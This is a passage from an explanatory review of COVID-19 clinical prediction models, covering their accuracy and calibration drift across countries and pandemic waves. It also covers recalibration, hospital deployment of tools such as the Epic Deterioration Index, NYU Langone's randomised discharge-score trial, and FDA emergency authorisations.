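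| Zhou | Intensive care | Age, breathing rate, blood pressure, smoking, fever, kidney disease | 0.74 (0.64–0.82) | 69 |

The models ranked patients well, perhaps partly because the patients' ages varied widely. The median age was 43, and a quarter of the patients were 31 or younger. Zhang's model had the highest AUROC, but only about 0.70 in the data that de Jong and colleagues pooled, so it may not perform as well elsewhere.

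This model's predicted risks were also the least accurate, with more than four deaths for each one it predicted. Its developers had built it with data from Chinese patients with a median age of 61, about 4% of whom died. The patients in the nine countries were much younger, which lowered their predicted risks, yet 9% of them died. A hospital that sent home every patient the model rated as low risk would have sent home many who were in serious danger.

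The other three models erred in the opposite direction for the patients they rated at highest risk, predicting far more deaths or intensive care admissions than occurred. All four calibration slopes were below 1, from 0.37 for Zhou's model to 0.85 for Berzuini's. The result for Zhou's model is the least certain, because 52% of the patients had no record of whether they went to intensive care, and the researchers did not know which hospitals had an intensive care unit.

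Damen and colleagues advise against using any of the four in these countries without updating them. In the living review, they found only one model built with data from a low- or middle-income country, Algeria. They could not test it, because it needed several blood tests that the hospitals in their data did not routinely do.

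## Did the models stay accurate as the pandemic changed?

A model could also lose accuracy at the hospital that built it, because treatments, admission policies, the virus and people's immunity changed within two years. Researchers who retested models on later patients usually found that the models' ranking of patients by risk stayed more accurate than the predicted risks themselves. In several places the models predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred.

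### What changed after spring 2020

In June 2020 the researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by up to a third among hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Treatment changed quickly. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* (Knight, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports that 12% of patients in the original 4C Mortality Score study had received steroids, compared with 54% of British inpatients in the second wave. Doctors had also learned to lay patients on their fronts and to ventilate them more gently.

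Doctors gave steroids mainly to patients who needed oxygen, which could change how patients ranked by risk. A treatment that lowered everyone's odds of death equally would not. In the invented regression from earlier, a 70-year-old's risk of death is 31% with low oxygen saturation and 14% with normal saturation. If a drug cut the risk by a third in patients with low saturation and did nothing for the rest, the 70-year-old with low saturation would have a risk of 21%, and the model would overstate it by 10 points. Its estimate for normal saturation would still be right. Most pairs of patients would keep their order, but a few would change places. A 78-year-old with normal saturation, whose risk is still 21%, would now have the same risk as the 70-year-old with low saturation.

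Admission policy affects a model's accuracy because doctors respond to things that no model records, such as how exhausted a patient looks. If a hospital with spare beds starts admitting people who worry its doctors less, patients with a given score will be less ill on average than before, and fewer will die. A lower threshold for seeing or admitting some patients can even reverse a predictor's effect. *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for hospital admission* describes a Dutch model for general practice in which cancer and chronic lung disease lowered the predicted chance of admission. Its developers suggest that GPs may have been quicker to see such patients in person. The model's C index fell from 0.84 to 0.79 in the second wave.

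The Alpha variant, dominant in Britain's second wave, may have been deadlier than the original virus, while Omicron was milder. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) found that before the Delta variant became dominant, 16.2% of patients at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, died within 28 days, compared with 9.7% under Delta and 8.5% under Omicron. Treatment and vaccination changed over the same months, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the variants.

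### First-wave models on second-wave patients

COPE (COVID Outcome Prediction in the Emergency Department) is a Dutch regression model that predicts death within 28 days from age, vital signs and blood tests on arrival. Its developers used data from 5,831 patients who entered four hospitals between March and August 2020. NOCOS (Northwell COVID-19 Survival) is a similar model from New York, built on 12,163 patients from the same months. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability over time* (Van Klaveren, Zanos and colleagues, 2022) tested each model in both places on patients who arrived between September and December 2020, with 3,252 in the Netherlands and 2,137 in New York.

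| Model and test patients | AUROC | Calibration-in-the-large | Calibration slope | Average gap between predicted and observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE, Netherlands | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.8 points |
| COPE, New York | 0.78 | −0.33 | 0.82 | 2.9 points |
| NOCOS, New York | 0.77 | −0.50 | 1.33 | 5.1 points |
| NOCOS, Netherlands | 0.81 | −0.39 | 1.55 | 4.0 points |

COPE was almost perfectly calibrated in the Dutch test, but that test was easier than the one in New York. The Dutch death rate had barely changed, from 10.8% to 10.0%, while the New York rate had halved, from 21.0% to 10.1%.

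The Dutch result also depended on how the team handled the date of admission, which COPE includes. When predicting for later patients, they fixed that date at the end of the first wave. A version without the date, built on March patients alone, predicted that 17.1% of second-wave patients would die, which was 7 percentage points too high. Using the whole first wave cut the error to 2.3 points, and adding the date cut it to 0.5. In New York the same correction still left an error of 5.2 points. Van Klaveren and colleagues think the effects of the first wave lasted longer there.

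The team tested COPE's separate equation for intensive care admission on Dutch patients under 70. It predicted too many admissions because the share of patients admitted had fallen from 9.9% to 6.4%. But it still ranked these patients by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.83, and its predictors had stronger effects than in the first wave. The team suggests that doctors had become better at choosing the patients at highest risk. Only 45 of the 706 patients went to intensive care, so this is tentative.

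### Recalibration and its limits

Suppose a model predicts an average death rate of 30% for a hospital's 300 recent patients, 100 in each of three risk groups, but 45 of them (15%) died. Shifting the model's intercept to correct the average subtracts 1.04 from every patient's log-odds, which multiplies everyone's predicted odds of death by about 0.35.

The table shows what the shift does, and two ways in which the 45 deaths might have fallen.

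| Original predicted risk | Risk after the shift | Deaths per 100 if all odds fell equally | Deaths per 100 if treatment helped mainly the sickest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 2 | 5 |
| 30% | 13% | 13 | 18 |
| 55% | 30% | 30 | 22 |

If the odds of death fell equally for all patients, shifting the log-odds by a constant fully corrects the model. If treatment helped mainly the sickest, the shifted model still predicts 45 deaths in total, but it gives the low-risk group a 2% risk when 5% died. A hospital that discharged patients with a predicted risk below 3% would send this group home even though its actual risk was above the cutoff. Also multiplying the log-odds by a slope, here about 0.51, gives predicted risks of 6%, 15% and 24% for the three groups, which are much closer to the actual death rates.

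Even with both corrections, recalibration cannot improve how the model ranks patients, change the predictors' relative weights or add information the model lacks. The estimate is also rough, because 45 deaths among 300 patients give the death rate only to within about 4 percentage points.

*Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* (Valderrama-Beltrán, Cuervo-Rojas and colleagues, 2026) tested the 4C Mortality Score on 7,973 patients at seven Colombian emergency departments between March 2020 and September 2021. For every 100 deaths the score predicted, 57 occurred. This overprediction was worse after steroids came into routine use in July 2020, especially among high-risk patients. Correcting it required adjusting the slope as well as the intercept, which turned a predicted risk of 60% into 32% and one of 10% into 6%. Shifting the intercept alone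 would have given about 41% and 5%. The paper also reports that the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.73, which recalibration cannot cause. The gain may come from using the exact regression weights instead of whole points.

Levy and colleagues automated the procedure. They retrained NOCOS on 7,346 patients admitted to 11 Northwell hospitals before 23 April 2020, then tracked its accuracy for two years.

| Test | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and observed risk |
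|---|---|---|
| 1,889 patients at a twelfth hospital, spring 2020 | 0.772 | 4.7 points |
| 25,677 later patients, model unchanged | 0.758 | 11.9 points |
| The same patients, intercept updated | 0.753 | 2.1 points |
| The same patients, intercept and slope updated | 0.755 | 1.6 points |

After every 500 new patients, software checked the model's calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 3 points. Without updates, acting on the model's predictions would have been worse than applying the best single policy to everyone, over a wide range of risk thresholds. Boosted trees, a more flexible algorithm, drifted just as badly, with a gap of 10.9 points.

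This approach suits a large hospital group. Northwell admitted about 1,100 COVID-19 patients a month on average over those two years, so collecting 2,000 patients took roughly two months, plus 28 days to learn who had died. A hospital with a twelfth as many admissions would have needed nearly two years, though updating only the intercept requires fewer patients.

### A blood test that changed its meaning

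Recalibrating a model assumes that its predictors remain equally informative relative to one another. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), which several early models relied on, may not have. Medina-Hernández, Pérez-Navarro and colleagues began *Changes in lactate dehydrogenase on admission throughout the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) after struggling to recruit for a drug trial because too many patients had LDH below the required level. They compared LDH on admission with deaths among 843 patients at a large public hospital in Mexico City. For each period of the pandemic, they looked for a cut-off that would identify at least 80% of the patients who died.

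| Period | Patients | Died | LDH cut-off (IU/L) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2020 | 228 | 36% | 508 | 0.77 |
| June–August 2020 | 113 | 74% | 340 | 0.81 |
| September–November 2020 | 138 | 84% | 320 | 0.69 |
| December 2020–February 2021 | 188 | 66% | 313 | 0.71 |
| March–May 2021 | 80 | 41% | 268 | 0.72 |
| June–August 2021 | 47 | 30% | 259 | 0.64 |
| September–October 2021 | 49 | 24% | 243 | 0.65 |

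The cut-off fell by half, which would undermine any rule with a fixed limit, such as the 365 in the Wuhan decision tree. The loss of ranking ability is less certain, because the last two periods had only 14 and 12 deaths and their confidence intervals run from below 0.5 to above 0.8. The study also had complete records for only a third of its initial 2,510 patients, and death rates as high as 84% suggest these were not typical admissions.

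Medina-Hernández and colleagues rule out new treatment as the cause, because their hospital used steroids and anticoagulants throughout. They suspect vaccination or the Delta variant, but had no data on which variant infected each patient.

### The 4C Mortality Score in later waves

In the largest test over time, the score's developers, Knight and colleagues, applied it to 76,588 British patients who entered the study between August 2020 and February 2021, and concluded that it needed no recalibration. The death rates in its four risk groups were 1.5%, 9.5%, 32.8% and 63.9%, almost the same as in the first wave.

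Deaths at a given score had not fallen, which is surprising given how many more patients received steroids. The paper gives a death rate of 17.4%, but this includes only patients who died without first going to critical care or needing ventilatory support. Including all deaths, 25% of patients died, compared with about 30% when the score was first tested. The lower total probably reflects more patients with low scores. Knight and colleagues suggest that the Alpha variant may have been deadlier, which could have offset the benefit of steroids. In December 2020 the score predicted too few deaths, with the actual odds of death about 1.3 times the predicted odds.

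Smaller studies also found that the models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable. *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients* reported an AUROC of 0.81 in Ontario's first wave, 0.74 in the second and 0.76 in the third, with overlapping margins of error.

By 2022 the predicted risks were too high. Two studies covered periods when Omicron was dominant. *Is the 4C Score Still a Valid Item to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* (De Vito, Colpani and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,186 infected patients at an Italian university hospital. *Evaluation of risk prediction scores for adults hospitalized with COVID-19* (Maze, Williman and colleagues, 2024) covered 2,319 admissions in New Zealand, where 79% of the patients had received at least two vaccine doses.

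| Patients | Died | Deaths for every 100 predicted | C index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, August 2020–February 2021 | 25% | slightly over 100 | 0.78 |
| Colombia, March 2020–September 2021 | 11.3% | 57 | 0.71 |
| Italy, January–July 2022 | 13.5% | about 51 | 0.78 |
| New Zealand, January–May 2022 | 6.3% | about 41 | 0.87 |

The Italian figure comes from applying the original British death rates to the number of patients in each risk group. This gives about 312 expected deaths, compared with 160 actual deaths.

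The C index in New Zealand was probably high partly because the patients who died were much older than the survivors (median age 79 versus 56), which makes it easier to rank patients by risk. In Colombia, four of the seven hospitals are in Bogotá, about 2,600 metres above sea level, where healthy people have lower oxygen saturation. The score's cut-off of 92% may therefore separate patients less well there.

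CURB-65, the older pneumonia score, did nearly as well as 4C in New Zealand. Its C index there was 0.86, compared with 0.72 in Britain in 2020. Maze and colleagues think the illness had become more like ordinary pneumonia. Patients also arrived earlier, a median of 3 days after symptoms began, compared with 7 days in 2020.

After these shifts, the same score can support a different decision. In New Zealand, 55% of patients scored under 8 on the 4C score, and 0.9% of them died, compared with 9.9% of the British patients who had 4 to 8 points in 2020. A hospital that kept the 2020 limit of 3 points for considering care at home would have admitted many people at very low risk. Still, about 11 of the 146 New Zealand patients who died had scored under 8.

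De Vito and colleagues call for new scores that take account of vaccination and early antiviral drugs. In the New Zealand data, however, adding vaccination to the 4C score did not improve its predictions (P = 0.76). Much of the benefit of vaccination may come from keeping people out of hospital, and for patients who are still admitted, age, oxygen levels and blood tests may already show how ill they are.

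### When treatment makes a correct prediction look wrong

A model's errors are hard to interpret when doctors treat the patients it flags. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as having a 40% risk of death without treatment, gives the other 900 a 5% risk, and is exactly right. The table shows what researchers would measure if the flagged patients received a drug.

| | Deaths among the 100 flagged | Deaths among the other 900 | C index |
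|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40 | 45 | 0.70 |
| Drug halves the risk | 20 | 45 | 0.61 |
| Drug cuts the risk to 5% | 5 | 45 | 0.50 |

In the last row the model seems no better than guessing, although doctors who acted on it saved 35 lives. Recalibrating it could then do harm. If the hospital recalibrated the model after the drug had halved the risk, the flagged patients' predicted risk would drop to 20%. If its doctors gave the drug only to patients above 30%, they would stop treating these patients, and the death rate would return to 40 in every 100. Treatment may also explain why high-risk Colombian patients died less often than predicted after July 2020, since 87% of the whole group received dexamethasone. The score may have been roughly right about their risk without the drug.

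Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022), in *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, checked how 33 early COVID-19 models dealt with treatment. In 21 of the papers, the developers recommended their model for deciding whom to treat but had not estimated the risk without that treatment. Most of these developers ignored the treatment, and some counted it as part of the outcome.

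The choice changes the number a doctor sees. Prosepe and colleagues used records of 22,251 Dutch inpatients to estimate 28-day risks for the same 75-year-old man with two other illnesses:

| Question | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Will he die or go to intensive care? | 46% |
| Will he die, given the care patients usually received? | 40% |
| Will he die if he never goes to intensive care? | 39% |
| Will he die before reaching intensive care? | 33% |

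A doctor deciding who needs an intensive care bed wants the answer to the third question. That answer should be higher than the answer to the second, since intensive care presumably saves some people, but it was slightly lower. Prosepe and colleagues attribute this to missing data on oxygen saturation and breathing rate, without which the analysis could not fully separate the effect of intensive care from the fact that sicker patients were sent there.

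The Italian data have the same problem. Among patients with 9 to 14 points on the 4C score, 9% of those who received early antiviral drugs died, compared with 16% of those who did not. Doctors chose who got the drugs, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the patients. Knight and colleagues warn that the 4C scores do not give a patient's separate risks with and without a particular treatment, which are difficult to predict.

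## Were any of the models used at the bedside, and did they help?

Accuracy tests, like those in the last two sections, cannot show whether a model helped patients. To help, a model had to be switched on, staff had to act differently because of its scores, and patients had to do better as a result. Many American hospitals switched models on in 2020, but there is much less evidence that staff acted on the scores. A randomised trial in New York that followed patients to discharge and beyond found no benefit.

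### Hospitals that switched a model on

MedCity News, a health industry site, surveyed 80 hospitals between January and April 2021 (Elise Reuter, *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*, 2021). Of the 26 that replied, 12 had used machine learning or other automated systems in their response to the pandemic. That is 46% of the hospitals that replied, but it would be 15% of all 80 if none of the others had used such tools. Large hospitals and academic centres used them most.

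The hospitals used models for several jobs besides predicting deterioration on the wards. The Cleveland Clinic first predicted who was likely to test positive, because tests were scarce. Later it predicted which infected people would need hospital care, so that nurses could decide which patients to phone at home every day. Other hospitals used models to rank patients for antibody treatment. Duke Health, Dignity Health and the University of California, San Francisco, decided not to use any models. Erich Huang, Duke's chief officer for data quality, doubted that a model suited to last month's conditions would suit next month's.

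It is hard to establish even which models hospitals were using. Wynants told MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) that some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with software vendors, and that doctors sometimes said they were not allowed to name their tools. Other hospitals said they were using a tool only for research, which left it unclear how much doctors relied on it. Stanford's hospital system said in 2020 that it was not using AI to manage COVID-19 inpatients, according to KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Tests The Value Of Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*. Reuter reports that it started with a commercial score before building its own model, though the two accounts may describe different months.

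The University of California, San Diego, had spent 18 months working on a program that colours the areas of a chest X-ray where there may be pneumonia. When the pandemic arrived, the hospital put it into service in two weeks and ran it on every chest X-ray, more than 6,000 by the time KFF Health News reported on it. The program looks for signs of disease and does not predict how the patient will fare. The hospital's chief information officer said that doctors reported the tool influenced their decisions about a third of the time. Most hospitals could not report this much about use, but the figure relies on doctors' own accounts and does not show whether their decisions improved.

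### The Epic Deterioration Index

The most widely used score, the Deterioration Index, predated the pandemic. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals' electronic records, built it from more than 130,000 hospital stays between 2012 and 2016. The software combines age, vital signs, nursing assessments and blood tests into a number from 0 to 100, and recalculates it every 15 minutes. A high number means a high risk that the patient will soon die or need intensive care, resuscitation or an emergency team. Epic has not published the weight it gives each input.

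In April 2020 the health news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index to predict which COVID-19 patients would become critically ill, while many of them were still struggling to check that it worked for the new disease. KFF Health News' summary of the report, *‘Err On The Side Of Patient Care’*, noted that hospitals would normally have tested the index on hundreds of patients first. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical technology, called using the index before validating it "pandemic exceptionalism".

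Epic replied that the model had been validated on data from more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients at 21 organisations. On its website, however, Epic used the same two figures to show how widely the model was used, and cited a study at six health systems as evidence that it worked. Another Epic page, *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients*, quotes a doctor in Washington State who said the model was "helping save lives". The doctor may have been right, but could not have known without a comparison with similar patients whose doctors did not see the score.

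The first independent evaluation came from the University of Michigan. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the index on 392 hospital stays by 369 adults with COVID-19 between 9 March and 20 May 2020. The hospital had calculated the index since 2018 without showing it to doctors, so the scores could not have changed anyone's care. In 103 stays (26%) the patient died, went on a ventilator or needed intensive care. The index predicted these outcomes with an AUROC of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84).

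This is respectable for a score that its developers had never fitted to COVID-19, and similar to the best models in the London test. A hospital needs a threshold to act on the score, and the intensive care doctors on the team chose 68.8 as the threshold for high risk. About 55 patients reached it, and 74% of them deteriorated. But an alarm at this level would have caught only 39% of the 103 patients who deteriorated. The median warning time was 24 hours, although for a quarter of the patients it was less than an hour and a half.

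The team also asked whether a low score could identify patients who might safely move to a less intensive setting. Of the 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not deteriorated, 19% later did. Among those whose score had never passed 37.9, the rate was 10%, about half as high but still a lot for patients a hospital is thinking of moving to a building with fewer doctors. The AUROC for this task was only 0.65.

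Singh and colleagues found that the index fluctuated a good deal, partly because it uses only the latest value of each measurement, and that it overstated the risk if read as a percentage. They excluded 27 patients who were still in hospital without an event. This practice can make a model look better than it is, but here it affected few people.

A second study, *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, compared the index with PICTURE, a model the researchers had built themselves, on 607 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients. The index had an AUROC of 0.80 and PICTURE had 0.85. For predictions made at least 24 hours before the event, the figures fell to 0.74 and 0.81. Both studies measured the index's accuracy, but not whether patients were better off in hospitals that used it.

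Reuter reports that Michigan's rapid response teams, who go to patients who seem to be getting worse, used the score to help decide whom to check on. Singh and colleagues state that it was not part of any clinical protocol during their study, so this use presumably came later.

### A New York model for patients who would do well

Doctors at NYU Langone, the New York hospital group behind the X-ray network described earlier, thought another deterioration alarm would change little. The group already had a general alarm, and its intensive care units were taking only patients who needed a bed immediately, so forecasting future need would not have changed who got one. The hospitals needed more ward beds, and sending people home safely frees beds without requiring more staff.

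*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Razavian, Major and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicted which patients would go the next 96 hours without dying, being discharged to a hospice, entering intensive care, needing oxygen beyond 6 litres a minute through a nasal tube, or returning to hospital after going home.

The team used 3,345 admissions to four hospitals between 3 March and 26 April 2020. They first trained several models on 65 variables, and boosted trees did best. The hospital's record system could not easily run such a model live, so they looked for the variables that explained most of its predictions and fitted a logistic regression to 13 of them. These were mainly breathing and oxygen measurements, with some blood tests. They left out age because removing it did not make the predictions worse.

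The regression had an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out patients, nearly as good as the boosted trees. As with CO-RISK, much of this performance came from the oxygen device, because needing a mask or a ventilator was part of the outcome. The AUROC fell to 0.78 when the team looked only at times when patients were on less oxygen than that, which is when a doctor might consider discharge.

The team then built the model into the electronic record, where it updated each patient's score every 30 minutes. Staff saw an oval coloured green for low risk, orange for moderate or red for high. Hovering over it showed recent scores and the measurements that had contributed most, so a doctor could discount a score based on a badly recorded breathing rate. If a measurement was missing, the software showed no score.

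Before the launch, doctors and medical students reviewed 30 patients with green scores. In 23 cases the green score made clinical sense, and it often came a day or two before the patient's own team started planning discharge. In the other cases the patient usually had another problem the model did not cover, such as an untreated dental abscess.

The scores went live on 15 May 2020. The table shows the share of predictions followed by 96 hours without trouble, first in the held-out patients and then in the first ten days of live use.

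| Colour | Held-out patients, March–April | Live use, 15–24 May |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Orange | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Red | 7.9% | 23.5% |

In live use, the model's AUROC was 0.87. Patients in every group did better than the model predicted, and the red group had three times as many good outcomes as before, which fits the fall in severe outcomes over those weeks. The green scores, the ones that mattered for discharge, remained reliable. They made up 41% of all predictions and 68% of the predictions that were followed by a good outcome.

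These figures are less certain than they look. The 109,913 live predictions came from only 445 patients, or about 250 each, and successive scores for one person are nearly the same. Razavian and colleagues report a confidence interval for the AUROC of 86.8 to 86.9%, which is almost as narrow as if each prediction came from a different patient.

### What happened when doctors saw the scores

NYU Langone randomised patients from the day its model went live in 2020, which was rare. *Evaluating the Effect of a COVID-19 Predictive Model to Facilitate Discharge* (Major, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the result. The software allocated each admission using a patient number that staff could not easily see. Doctors saw the score for half the patients, while for the other half the software calculated it but showed only a grey "NA". The researchers expected green scores to give doctors the confidence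 to send patients home sooner.

The trial was planned to last four to six weeks, according to KFF Health News. It ran for 207 days, until 7 December, as cases fell over the summer and rose again. The software scored 1,415 admissions. The main analysis left out 405 of them, a similar share from each group, because the patient had died, gone to intensive care or never had a green score. That left 1,010 patients, 513 with the score shown and 497 with it hidden.

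| Outcome | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Median days from first green score to discharge | 3.23 | 3.18 |
| Median days in hospital | 4.50 | 4.20 |
| Died in hospital or went to a hospice | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Came back to hospital within 30 days of discharge | 18.0% | 20.9% |
| Died within 30 days of discharge | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Any of these adverse events | 25.3% | 26.8% |

The first row shows the main outcome, and the difference of 0.05 days is just over an hour. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a half-day reduction, so it is fairly good evidence against a benefit of that size.

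Major and colleagues conclude that showing the score was safe. The data are consistent with that but cannot establish it. By a standard formula, the rate of adverse events with the score could plausibly be anywhere from 3 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than without it. More importantly, doctors seem to have done little with the score, so it had little chance to cause harm.

The evidence on use is incomplete because the record system counted only how often it displayed the score, not for which doctors or patients. The summary page that included the score opened about four times per patient per week. In early 2021 the team checked use among general medicine doctors at the main Manhattan hospital. Of the 22 who had regularly treated COVID-19 patients, only five had added the score to a patient list.

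Even doctors who looked at the score may have gained little. The software gave no alert when a patient turned green, so a doctor who checked each morning could find out up to 23.5 hours late, and the trial's aim was to save 12 hours. Staff had also heard about the score mainly in the first weeks, along with many other messages about COVID-19, and nobody was assigned to review the green patients and ask why they were still in the hospital.

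Some patients could not have left sooner anyway. Some nursing homes required a negative test before admitting anyone, which could add days. When the surge passed and beds were free, doctors preferred to keep even stable patients until they no longer needed oxygen. Only about half of the 1,010 patients had COVID-19 as their main diagnosis. Patients who were in hospital for another reason and happened to test positive would often be green from the start but still need to stay.

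Randomising by patient also meant that the same doctors treated both groups. A doctor who learned from the visible scores what a low-risk patient looked like could have used that knowledge when treating patients whose scores were hidden, which would shrink any difference between the groups. This effect was probably small, because few doctors used the score.

The live test suggests the predictions were fairly good, but showing them on a screen during the trial did not get people home sooner. The hospital group planned to withdraw the model afterwards, and Major and colleagues said they would randomise all their future systems and insist on a way to trace who used them.

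### Software with emergency authorisation

American regulators do not review most software that only advises doctors. Reuter found that no hospital in the survey had regulatory clearance for a model it had built itself. Two companies sought authorisation for programs that predict deterioration, and the regulator's documents show how much evidence this required.

On 26 May 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised CLEWICU, made by the Israeli company CLEW Medical, for emergency use. It predicts which intensive care patients will need intubation, or drugs to support the heart and blood pressure, within the next eight hours. On 24 September the FDA authorised COViage, made by the Californian company Dascena, which predicts similar events for patients with confirmed COVID-19 at any point in their hospital stay.

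The FDA can grant emergency authorisation without proof that patients benefit. It had to conclude that it was reasonable to believe the product may be effective, that its benefits probably outweighed its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative existed. For both products it relied on tests on past patients. It barred CLEW from suggesting in its advertising that the system was safe or effective. A month after the authorisation, the FDA let CLEW replace the performance figures in its leaflet for doctors, after the validation tests were corrected. In February 2021 CLEW announced that the software had ordinary clearance for predicting dangerously unstable circulation.

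COViage is easier to assess because its figures are public. It is a boosted-tree model with seven inputs: age, sex, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. It does not use oxygen saturation, the best single predictor of deterioration in the London study. The software runs once per patient, as soon as all seven inputs are available, and does not update the result.

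The FDA's *COViage Instructions for Use* give the results from three hospitals that had not supplied training data. For predicting mechanical ventilation, the sensitivity was 0.72 and the specificity 0.51. The document gives no patient counts, but its percentages and margins of error fit exactly one natural reading, a group of 186 patients of whom 25 went on a ventilator:

| COViage result | Went on a ventilator | Did not |
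|---|---|---|
| High risk | 18 | 79 |
| Not high risk | 7 | 82 |

COViage put 97 patients, more than half the total, in the high-risk group. That group included 18 of the 25 patients who ended up on a ventilator, about five more than a random selection of 97 would be expected to include. A ward that watched only the flagged patients more closely would have missed the other seven. A patient with a "high risk" result had a 19% chance of needing a ventilator, compared with 8% for a patient with a "not high risk" result.

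According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool gains FDA emergency approval to help treat COVID-19 patients*, Dascena also compared its algorithm with an older bedside score, the Modified Early Warning Score, in 197 patients at five hospitals and reported that the algorithm did better. The comparison is useful, but it still measures accuracy rather than whether the tool helped patients. The FDA told doctors to combine the result with everything else they knew and never to base a decision on it alone, which is reasonable advice for a tool this weak.

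### Rationing beds and ventilators

In spring 2020, the public feared that hospitals would run out of ventilators and let software choose who got one. The closest documented case is at the University of Michigan. In March 2020, its health system expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold, and prepared a field hospital in an indoor running track. About two weeks before the planned opening, it turned to the Epic index to pick patients stable enough to go there.

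Singh told Reuter that the team did not think it was safe enough to base decisions on a group in which 90% would avoid intensive care. The team would still have considered using the threshold if patients had far outnumbered beds, but the surge never reached that point.

A Stanford model predicted which patients would need a ventilator within two days, and their risk of death on admission. Researchers tested it on 159 patients and planned to start using it in early 2021, but dropped the plan when cases fell. Reuter describes hospitals that used models to allocate swabs, antibody treatment and nurses' phone calls, but none that used one to allocate ventilators. A hospital may still have done so, given the secrecy that Wynants ran into.

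NICE's official flowchart for deciding who should get critical care in England relied on the Clinical Frailty Scale and a doctor's judgement rather than a statistical model.

### How a poor model could harm patients

The most direct harm is false reassurance. In the New York model's live test, about 7% of green scores were followed by an adverse event within four days, even though these patients had nurses and oxygen available in hospital. A doctor who discharged patients on the colour alone would have sent home some who then deteriorated. In the Michigan data, the equivalent figure for low scores was 10% over the rest of the stay.

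The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020) lists this risk for COViage, along with false alarms that lead to the wrong treatment and doctors relying too much on the result. But it then calls the risk of missing a patient low because the software gives no negative alerts. The instructions for use contradict this, since one of the three results on the doctor's screen is "Not High Risk". Of the patients who needed a ventilator, 28% had that result.

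False alarms do harm more slowly. Nurses who answer 79 needless alarms for 18 useful ones have less time for other patients and may start to ignore the alarms.

A model can also be wrong about a particular group of patients. Before the pandemic, Ziad Obermeyer, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had shown that a program several hospitals used to choose patients for extra care was biased against Black patients because its developers had used the cost of past care as a measure of need. COVID-19 models could have the same problem, because many of them predicted admission to hospital or intensive care, which depends on who gets access to care as well as on who is ill. In the Cleveland Clinic's model for hospital admission, a patient's race counted for far more than any chronic illness. Singh and colleagues found no differences by race or sex in the Epic index, but with only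 392 stays, their margins of error were too wide to rule out such differences.

Rationing would make such errors very hard to detect. Suppose a hospital short of ventilators withholds them from 20 patients because a model gives each a 90% risk of death, when half of them would have survived with a ventilator. All 20 die. The model predicted 18 deaths, so it looks slightly too optimistic, and no accuracy test on the hospital's records could find the mistake.

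Most of the hospitals in Reuter's survey did not tell patients when a model was part of their care, so patients had little chance to object.

### Did none of them help?

In July 2021 MIT Technology Review reported in a headline that hundreds of AI tools had been built for COVID-19 and none had helped. The article added that some were potentially harmful. Many later discussions have started from this verdict, and the evidence for it is worth examining.

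The MIT Technology Review article is based on three sources. The first is a report by the Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, on workshops it held in late 2020, whose participants agreed that AI had made little if any difference. The second is the living review by Wynants and colleagues, which then covered 232 models. They judged none fit for clinical use and two promising enough to test further. The third is the review of imaging models by Roberts, Driggs and colleagues. According to the article, they looked at 415 tools and found none fit for use, but they assessed only about 60 papers in detail.

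Both reviews graded the reliability of the published accuracy figures, but neither measured what happened to patients in hospitals that used a model. Most of the models they covered had probably never been used on a ward. The article also quotes Wynants as fearing that some tools in use had harmed patients. That fear is reasonable given the error rates above, but the article describes no patient who was harmed.

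The NYU Langone trial was published later, but its result is consistent with the verdict. The trial tested only one model, displayed passively, for one decision, so it leaves open whether an alarm for deterioration or a score that someone was assigned to act on would have helped.

By mid-2021 nobody had shown that a prediction model improved outcomes for COVID-19 patients. Most of the models could not have helped, because no hospital used them. A few were in use, such as the Epic index, but nobody knew whether they helped. Neither the hospitals that called these tools useful nor the critics who called them useless had a comparison group.

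Finding out whether the models reduced deaths would have taken large trials. If 25% of patients die and a model could cut that to 23%, a trial needs about 7,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, ten times as many as NYU Langone enrolled. It would need even more if it randomised whole wards to stop doctors from applying what they learned in one group to patients in the other. RECOVERY, the British trial that proved the value of dexamethasone, showed that hospitals could run studies on that scale during the pandemic.

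## Why did so many teams make the same mistakes, and what changed afterwards?

Hundreds of separate teams did the prediction research, usually with their own small datasets, whereas the RECOVERY trial enrolled patients across Britain under a single protocol. Wynants and colleagues call much of the prediction work "ill informed and disjointed". Researchers have blamed the mistakes on the rush, poor access to data, missing expertise, weak peer review and a career system that rewards new models. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

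### The rush

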